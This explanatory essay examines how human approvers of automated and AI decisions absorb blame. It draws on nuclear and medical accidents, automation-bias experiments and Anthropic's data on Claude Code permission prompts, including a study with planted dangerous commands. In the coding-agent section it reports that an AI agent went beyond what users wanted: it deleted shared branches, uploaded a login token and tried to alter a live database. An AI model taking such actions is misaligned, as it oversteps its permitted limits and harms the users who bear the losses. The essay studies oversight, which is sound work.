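# Human approvers as liability sinks: moral crumple zones in approval-gated AI

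## What moral crumple zones and liability sinks are

Many automated systems may act only after a person agrees. For example, a coding assistant proposes a command and waits for a click, or a hospital's software drafts a note and waits for a signature. This step is called an approval gate, and the person who decides is the approver. Organisations install these gates to catch the machine's errors, but a gate also links a particular person to the result. The approver can become a moral crumple zone, which is someone who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The approver can also become a liability sink, which is a person or organisation onto whom legal liability for a system's errors is shifted.

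A case from a London doctors' practice shows how an error passes through an approval gate. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for diabetics. He had never had diabetes, but his medical record contained a summary written by Annie, Anima Health's AI tool for processing incoming documents. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary instead listed chest pain, probable heart disease, type 2 diabetes and medicines with doses, and gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, "Health City".

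Dr Matthew Noble, a representative of the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that a human has to review every document before Annie can file it. The reviewer in this case, a member of staff known as a medical summariser, spotted the mistake and began a corrected version, but was distracted and saved the original by accident. Noble called the episode a "one-off case of human error". Anima did not answer Nolan's questions. Another NHS employee thought such human errors were "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

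Both descriptions are accurate. A person saved the wrong file, but could not have made that mistake if the software had not invented an illness. The choice of description still matters, because "human error" suggests the staff need talking to, while "inaccurate summaries" suggests a problem with the product. The harm in this case seems to have been limited to an unnecessary letter and a worried evening.

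### Elish's concept

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people end up protecting the technology instead, because the nearest human operator is treated as the faulty component and the technology keeps its reputation as faultless.

Elish writes that a person may come to fill this role "accidentally or intentionally". An earlier summary of the argument, in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, used the same phrase but also called the human a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. The 2019 article dropped "intended", so the published concept describes only where blame ends up and how the structure of a system sends it there. Anyone claiming that a company planned this needs separate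 evidence.

Elish's definition mentions both legal and moral responsibility, but the article studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and expressly leaves aside theories of legal liability. Elish suggests that press coverage and official accident reports may carry the public's view of fault into formal proceedings, and that people who believe they are at fault may never use their legal rights. Both suggestions are plausible, but the article does not test either.

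### Three Mile Island

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The others include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain away, but the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The operators believed the system held too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. The reactor lacked adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its core melted.

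Two weeks later a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error". Elish finds the same explanation in later coverage, including a television documentary twenty years later in which a journalist said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left it alone.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but held that "operator error" did not explain the fundamental causes. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. No instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. Training had left even senior operators unprepared, and the written procedures could be read in a way that led to the wrong action. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at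 Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system, had warned that operators in a similar incident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling, and had urged the company to send out clear instructions. The company sent none. The Commission traced these failings to the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator.

The legal consequences also fell on companies. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983), Babcock & Wilcox settled a $4 billion lawsuit over the accident by promising the plant's owner up to $37 million in rebates. The ABA Journal's *Feb. 29, 1984* reports that the utility, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, paid $45,000 in penalties and set up a $1 million fund for emergency preparedness. That charge concerned false statements about leak tests, not the meltdown itself. The people in the headlines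 were not defendants in either case, so Three Mile Island is a good example of a moral crumple zone but not of a liability sink.

### The Therac-25

Elish also offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample, in which blame went to the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, this computer-controlled radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known cases.

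*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) draws on lawsuits and government files, and its details at first make the operator easy to blame. The machine had an approval gate. When it detected what it classed as a minor problem, it paused until someone pressed "P" for "proceed". A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The error messages were often just the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator testified that her instruction had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

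In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, a radiation machine operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, corrected the mistake within seconds and switched on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". Its dose monitor showed that it had delivered only 6 of 202 units, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient was alone in a shielded room, with the video link unplugged and the audio link broken. His doctors had prescribed 180 rads of radiation, but he received between 16,500 and 25,000, according to later simulations. He died five months later. Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the fault and told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient.

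Three weeks later the same thing happened to another patient, with the same operator at the console. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with her to repeat what she had typed, which she remembered exactly. They found that the fault occurred when the operator edited the prescription quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986, and in June the *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline.

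Elish compares Three Mile Island with the Therac-25 and infers three conditions that make a moral crumple zone likely to form. The first is timing. Blame settles on the operator in the first days after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. The second is what the operator could know and do. The operators at Three Mile Island could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it, whereas the Therac-25 operator, on Elish's account, had no way of knowing unless a patient complained. The third is whether the machine worked as designed. The Therac-25 did not, but Elish argues that the automated system at Three Mile Island did, and that the trouble lay in how people had designed and maintained it.

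These are hypotheses drawn from a handful of accidents, and the Therac-25 fits them less neatly than Elish suggests. Elish wrongly describes the machine as releasing a low dose, and says the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, although the headline came about a year after it. The timing argument still holds, because the regulator had faulted the machine seven weeks before that headline. The point about the operator's position is weaker. The Tyler operator did have a warning but could not interpret it, so her situation was closer to that of the operators at Three Mile Island than to that of someone with no warning. She was probably protected because she and Hager could reproduce the fault on demand. An approver who cannot do that, because the system gives a different answer each time or because nobody recorded what it proposed, has a much harder case to make.

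The condition about design matters most for approval gates. Noble told Nolan that Anima's software "only suggests" codes and a summary to a human reviewer. If a tool is only meant to suggest, a bad suggestion hardly counts as a malfunction, and the review is the only step that can visibly fail.

### What an approver needs in order to have control

Whether it is fair to blame an approver depends on how much control the approver really had, and control has four parts.

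An approver needs to know what the system proposes to do, and enough of the facts to tell whether it is right. "Malfunction 54" supplied neither. The approver also needs time and attention free of other demands, since nobody can think about any one of a hundred simultaneous alarms. They need the skill to recognise an error and know what to do about it, which the training at Three Mile Island had not provided. Finally, they need the authority to refuse in practice as well as on paper, and they have less of it than their job description states if their manager counts every rejection as a delay.

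*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that people who answer for an organisation's decisions must have both discretion and something to lose. On this view, people in moral crumple zones have something to lose but lack discretion.

When any of the four is badly lacking, the result is hollow oversight, meaning human review that exists on paper but catches few errors. The London summariser is a borderline case. The summariser had the information and skill to spot the mistake, and evidently the authority to correct it, but had a momentary lapse of attention. "Human error" is therefore a fairer description there than it was at Three Mile Island. It would be less fair if the practice expected each summariser to check a very large number of documents with many invented diagnoses among them.

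### Liability sinks and the legal terms behind them

The second term, "liability sink", comes from medicine and is modelled on the heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn that a doctor who has the final say over an AI system's recommendation may draw off liability in the same way, despite having little part in how the system reached that recommendation.

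A moral crumple zone concerns blame from the public, an employer or the approver's own conscience, while a liability sink concerns who is legally answerable and who pays. The two often coincide, but an insurer can settle a claim against a doctor without publicity, and an operator can lose their reputation without being sued. A sink can also be an organisation. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, has used the term in urging ministers to change the law, and has warned that the health service could be sued as well as its doctors. The Society has an obvious interest in who is held liable, and the foundation that carries its initials funded the work by Lawton and colleagues, which is a reason to check the argument but hardly a reason to dismiss it.

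Five legal terms recur in the debate. Suppose that a doctor had trusted the false record in London, prescribed insulin and injured the patient.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care towards someone who is legally owed it. The patient would have to show that the doctor or the summariser fell below the standard expected of a competent person in that job, and that this caused the injury.

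Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in their work. The practice might therefore pay the full amount, but, as Lawton and colleagues point out, only after a finding that the employee was at fault. That finding stays with the employee even if the practice pays.

Product liability makes a manufacturer legally responsible for harm from a defective product. In many legal systems this liability is strict, meaning the injured person does not have to prove fault. The patient would still have to identify and prove the defect in Annie, which can be slow and expensive when software is opaque. The European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026).

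Comparative fault divides damages according to each party's share of the fault. If a court put the loss at £100,000 and assigned 80 per cent of the fault to the summariser and 20 per cent to Anima, the summariser's share would be £80,000 and Anima's would be £20,000. Vicarious liability would then make the practice liable for the summariser's £80,000.

Indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. A supplier can indemnify its customers, or a contract can require the customer to indemnify the supplier. Contracts can also limit what a supplier owes, and *Humans Outside the Loop* lists such limits among the things that distance the makers of AI products from the harm those products cause. The party a court holds responsible may therefore not be the one that ends up paying.

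### Four claims that need separate evidence

The conclusion that companies keep people at approval gates to take the blame rests on four claims, and any of them could be true while the next is false. A story like the one in London does not establish all four by itself.

The most basic problem is that approvers miss errors. The catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong requests that the approver rejects, would show this. Companies more often have the approval rate, the share of all requests that the approver accepts. It is a poor substitute because someone who accepts 99 requests in 100 may not be checking them, or may be supervising a system that is right 99 times in 100.

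The next claim is that approvers get blamed for what they miss. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot, and who is blamed when the chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found in experiments that participants shifted responsibility onto the human member of the team. The case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows that this does not always happen.

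It is harder to establish that firms keep approvers in place because they absorb blame, since that is a claim about motive. According to Fortune (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make the changes behind an outage in December 2025. Amazon told CRN that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). This statement doesn't settle the question of motive, because a company would say the same thing whether it was deflecting blame from its product or its engineers had misconfigured the controls. Firms also have other reasons to keep an approver. For example, a clinician must review the output of any medical device in Annie's category, whatever the practice or Anima might prefer.

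The last claim is that the law rewards the practice. Lawton and colleagues offer some support for this, noting that software classed as support for a clinician reaches the market more cheaply and quickly than software classed as diagnostic. But the law also creates opposite incentives. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a report that YouTube automates copyright takedowns partly because a human reviewer would raise expectations of a costly legal analysis of each video. They also discuss the prospect that malpractice law will push doctors to defer to medical software once following its advice becomes the accepted standard of care. Doctors would still sign, but would risk liability for disagreeing with the software.

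## Why people who approve automated decisions stop catching errors

An approver can miss an error in two ways. Suppose software reads a chest X-ray and a radiologist signs the report. If the software overlooks a tumour and the radiologist, seeing no alert, overlooks it too, that is an error of omission. If the software marks healthy tissue as a tumour and the radiologist agrees, that is an error of commission. Both stem from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. A closely related idea, automation complacency, means monitoring a machine less closely when it has usually been reliable.

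### Experiments with students and pilots

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The psychologist Linda Skitka published the best-known early experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, and describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and gauges. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at another six.

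Students without the aid caught an average of 97 per cent of the six unannounced events, while students with the aid caught 59 per cent of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, because it helped them on the many occasions when it was right. Anyone looking only at the remaining errors could easily blame the students, since the right answer was in plain view each time. But the students had underestimated how often the aid announced events, guessing 81 per cent on average when the true figure was 94. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although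 the correlation can't show which came first.

Professional pilots make the same mistakes, so inexperience does not explain these results. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. In one scenario, pilots received an engine fire message that no other instrument confirmed, and they shut the engine down anyway. Some later remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. Such false memories would make it hard for an approver to recount accurately what they had checked.

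Adding a second person did not help much. In a further experiment, Skitka assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs, with the second member of each pair also doing multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some received training about automation bias. Half saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. None of these measures significantly affected errors of omission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that the training did reduce errors of commission, but that pairs followed wrong instructions as often as individuals did. The training probably helped only with errors of commission because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, while a missing alert gives no sign that a check is needed.

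Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that both complacency and bias arise because people with several things to do tend to withdraw attention from whatever the machine seems to be handling. They found the effects in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. That conclusion is a little too strong for errors of commission, given the results with pairs of students. Experiments that held people accountable for their decisions have had mixed results.

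### Rare errors and past reliability

Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that human observers detect a smaller share of signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. Researchers usually analyse these results with signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell a real signal from a false one) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting one). An approver whose criterion becomes stricter can catch fewer errors even if their sensitivity stays the same.

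A stricter criterion can be reasonable. Suppose a warning sign is ten times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. If one request in ten is harmful, a request with that sign has about a 53 per cent chance of being harmful. If one in a hundred is harmful, the chance is only about 9 per cent. An approver who refuses the request in the first case and accepts it in the second may be weighing the evidence correctly both times. Whether 9 per cent is low enough to accept depends on how bad the harm would be, and approvers often have no guidance on that.

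Boredom and fading alertness make approvers miss more errors. *Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study, examined people overseeing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Some of the agents' work contained silent defects, meaning faults with no visible sign. Participants who had just seen an obvious failure resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and only suggest a pattern, but if it holds, a single uneventful task undoes most of the benefit of having seen a failure. Participants often felt very confident after missing a defect, and seeing how the previous round had turned out did not correct this. An approver's assurance that they checked carefully is therefore weak evidence that they did.

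Approvers also check less carefully after a run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

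Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed, because every radiologist saw them. Wrong suggestions also weren't rare, at 12 in 40. The results show how readily specialists can defer to a supposed AI product after using it briefly, and they would presumably defer more to one that had worked well for a year.

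### Time pressure, framing and lost skill

Checking an automated decision takes time, and disagreeing with it usually takes more. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the tool's result may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means reassuring the patient, documenting the reasons and risking liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool is right.

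Refusing a decision can easily take more time than a busy approver has. Someone with 300 documents to review in six hours has 72 seconds for each. If a refusal takes ten minutes to write up, it uses the time for about eight other documents, and the approver must either rush those or fall behind. The time needed to check also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify independently.

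The approver may also see the case only as the machine presents it. The students at the flight simulator could always look at the gauges, but someone reading an AI-written summary may not have the original documents or the time to open them. Even when the evidence is in view, the machine's answer can become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Some people never look at the contrary evidence, some see it and discount it, and others look at it without taking it in. Putting the original documents on the screen helps only those who would otherwise not have looked. An explanation from the AI is not a dependable remedy either, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

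Framing matters because a second check is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues about doctors and language models. Suppose a model and a doctor each miss 10 per cent of tumours. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of tumours will get past both, but if they miss the same tumours, 10 per cent will, and the doctor's signature adds no safety. A doctor who reads the model's summary before looking at the scan is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

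The last cause, loss of skill, takes longer to appear. Research by NASA psychologist Stephen Casner, reported in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), indicated that pilots who rely too heavily on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. Medical Economics points to a similar decline among endoscopists who had worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. That evidence is observational, so other changes in their work may explain part of the decline. If the effect is real, a trial run when a hospital first installs a system will overstate how well its doctors can check that system years later.

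Some reviewers trust automated advice too little. Medical Economics also describes algorithm aversion, in which people override a machine even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. An approver can therefore reject a lot of correct advice and still approve some errors.

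### A trial with a failing heart-sound AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors who repeatedly disagree with a broken system eventually notice that it is broken. The researchers describe all 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The instructions said that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something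 was broken.

Half of the participants saw the advice before classifying each recording. The other half had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. Designers call this second approach cognitive forcing, and it is supposed to keep people from anchoring on the machine's advice.

Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Answering before seeing the advice did not help. In the last block, participants who answered first finished with 52 per cent correct, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers, while those who saw the advice first finished with 65 per cent. The initial answers of those who answered first had not become significantly less accurate over the session, so these participants must have changed correct answers to match advice that was always wrong.

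Schlicker and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the system. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a tool that is supposedly 96 per cent accurate may well conclude that the mistakes are their own. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the system's reliability unprompted, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

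The groups were small, so it is safer to conclude that answering first did not help than that it did harm. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing could reduce overreliance on AI, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites an earlier trial in which it failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. In this trial, every participant saw the four blocks in the same order, and the last block combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so the effects of order, wrong advice and mismatched pictures can't be separated. A real system would probably fail more gradually, which might be harder to notice, but a real doctor would have the patient's history and other tests to consult.

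In the last three blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its bad advice. But they were less accurate than unaided participants, which means they would have done better without the system. If a doctor missed a heart murmur under these conditions, an investigator could truthfully say that the doctor made the final decision, even though the software's advice may well have led the doctor to abandon the right answer.

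In the first block, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time and participants 81 per cent, so participants would have done better by accepting all its advice. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. A human check can therefore lower accuracy while a system works well and still be valuable when it fails.

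### Training, and trials where review went better

A trial in Pakistan shows the limits of training people in the weaknesses of AI. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

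The planted errors affected only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger. The doctors had more than twelve minutes per case, which suggests that automation bias can occur without severe time pressure. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

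Other recent trials are more encouraging. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, published in October 2026, physicians classified fatty deposits in neck arteries by type. The most common mistake was assigning the most advanced type to a lower category, which junior physicians did 88 times without AI and 21 times with help from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. However, in 33 of 800 readings (4.1 per cent), junior physicians were right without the AI and wrong with it. Many of those cases involved ambiguous wording or types that are hard to tell apart.

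That is a good result for patients, but the 4.1 per cent figure doesn't measure how often physicians missed the AI's errors. To measure that, the researchers would have to divide by the number of readings the AI got wrong, which is smaller than 800. If the AI made few mistakes, the physicians could have accepted a large share of them and still achieved a good result.

A trial in working clinics found no sign that doctors simply copied what an AI had written. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared notes by specialists who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by specialists who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is reassuring because the doctors were treating real patients, but it is only indirect evidence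 about catching errors, since the comparison did not track what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

It may also help to separate the review from the conversation with the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, that interviewed patients but withheld individual medical advice until a doctor had reviewed the case. The doctor could do this later, away from the patient. In simulated consultations, reviewing doctors strongly preferred AMIE's work to that of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors who followed the same rules. The study shows that this arrangement is workable, but a reviewer's preference for a well-prepared file is little evidence that they would notice an error in it.

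Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work. The heart-sound participants could check the AI's verdict only by interpreting a recording and pictures of its sound, and they had begun to doubt their own judgement. Physicians classifying artery deposits could go back to a written report. This difference may explain some of the gap in results, though the AI systems also had very different error rates.

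### What an approval rate can reveal

Researchers can measure catch rates in many of these experiments because they planted the errors and know where they are. A firm often has only the approval rate, and the following formula connects the two:

A = 1 − [pd + (1 − p)f]

A is the approval rate, p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the catch rate, and f is the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses. Correct refusals make up pd of all requests, needless refusals make up (1 − p)f, and the approver accepts the rest.

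If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the other 990, an approval rate of 99.0 per cent. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of harmful requests and refuses no harmless ones refuses 1.36 requests on average. That reviewer has an approval rate of about 99.9 per cent and lets through an average of 8.64 harmful requests.

| Reviewer | Catch rate (d) | Harmless requests refused (f) | Approval rate (A) | Harmful requests accepted, out of 10 |
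|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0 |
| Weak | 13.6% | 0% | 99.9% | 8.6 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 |
| Refuses only harmless requests | 0% | 1% | 99.0% | 10 |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the weak one differ by less than one percentage point. The reviewer in the last row catches nothing but refuses about ten harmless requests, and so has the same approval rate as the perfect reviewer. A high approval rate, or a slight drop in it, therefore does not prove whether oversight is working.

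The approval rate is more informative when harmful requests are common and someone knows roughly how common they are. If one request in five is harmful and the approver accepts 99 per cent of all requests, they refuse only 1 per cent. Even if every refusal were correct, they would catch only 5 per cent of the harmful requests.

In other situations a firm has to measure the catch rate directly, by auditing a sample of past decisions or by planting errors and counting how many the approver refuses. In a test with only ten errors, an approver who catches half of all errors in the long run could easily catch anywhere from two to eight. Planting more errors gives a more precise figure, but it also makes errors more common, which may make the approver more alert than usual. Errors were common in the medical trials too, appearing in 12 of 40 mammogram suggestions and 3 of 6 written cases. Doctors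 may miss a larger share when errors are rare, although they may also take more care with real patients than with invented ones.

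## Approval rates in coding agents, content moderation and insurance claims

Organisations rarely plant errors to find out how many their approvers catch. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did so in 2026 with people supervising a coding agent. Most of the evidence on content moderators and on doctors who review insurance claims comes from quotas, appeals, leaked documents and lawsuits.

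### Coding agents

Claude Code is an agent that edits software and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. The user saw the proposed action, usually in the middle of other work, and allowed or refused it.

An approver often can't judge a command just by reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which Claude deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change a live database. A command that deletes a branch looks the same whether the branch is an abandoned experiment or a colleague's only copy, so the approver has to know which it is or stop and find out.

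Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier post reported 93 per cent. Anthropic says the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, but neither post reports how long they spend on each.

When Claude instead presented a plan, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may well be right, but users can also reject a plan simply because they want something else built. Although the 39 per cent figure shows that users will say no when they understand what they are being offered, it is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan they liked.

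Many users have also switched off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any shell command and another 43 per cent allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The 97 per cent figure therefore excludes many actions that users allowed in advance without seeing them. If one of those actions destroys something, the log will still record that the user gave permission, perhaps weeks earlier and for a different purpose.

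### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

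Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, an automated check that uses an AI model to decide which actions to block, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to calculate the rest of the comparison.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
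|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of the 116 that it let through, so they helped least with the commands that most needed a second check. The 5 per cent figure is imprecise, however, because it rests on only six refusals.

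Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits the research on vigilance, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start.

Users refuse 3 per cent of prompts. If the 13.6 per cent catch rate held in everyday use, then by the approval-rate formula more than one prompt in five would have to be dangerous for dangerous commands to account for all of those refusals. That is very unlikely, so most refusals would be cases where the user disliked a harmless command or wanted Claude to do something else.

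The 13.6 per cent figure may not apply directly to working developers. Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default, so a poor result for human review supported a decision the company was making. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. More important, the testers weren't working on their own code. They had no colleagues' work to lose and could reasonably have assumed that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting. Developers might be more careful with a live database. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real dangerous commands often look like sensible steps towards what the user asked for.

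Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or auto mode blocked in the same study. Refusing every command would give a catch rate of 100 per cent. Anthropic did measure how often an earlier version of auto mode blocked harmless actions, and found that it blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 actions from ordinary use by its employees. That version missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

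Those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so at least some developers working on their own projects do catch such actions. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for a user who carefully checks every action. The tester study measures a different and probably more common kind of user.

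Evidence from real use is consistent with the study. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

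### Who answers for an approved command

When a coding agent deletes files or exposes a password, the developer or their employer bears the loss. Anthropic has told users in its security documentation for Claude Code that they are responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them, and its consumer terms limit the damages a subscriber can recover. Such terms are common in software. They make the user answerable for approval decisions that Anthropic's own study suggests most people get wrong.

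Amazon blamed "user error" for its December 2025 outage. Anthropic attributes all the examples it gives of its internal incidents to the model being "overeager", and doesn't mention whether an engineer had clicked "approve". The facts of the incidents differ, but Anthropic's account shows that a firm can describe an agent's mistake without blaming the nearest person.

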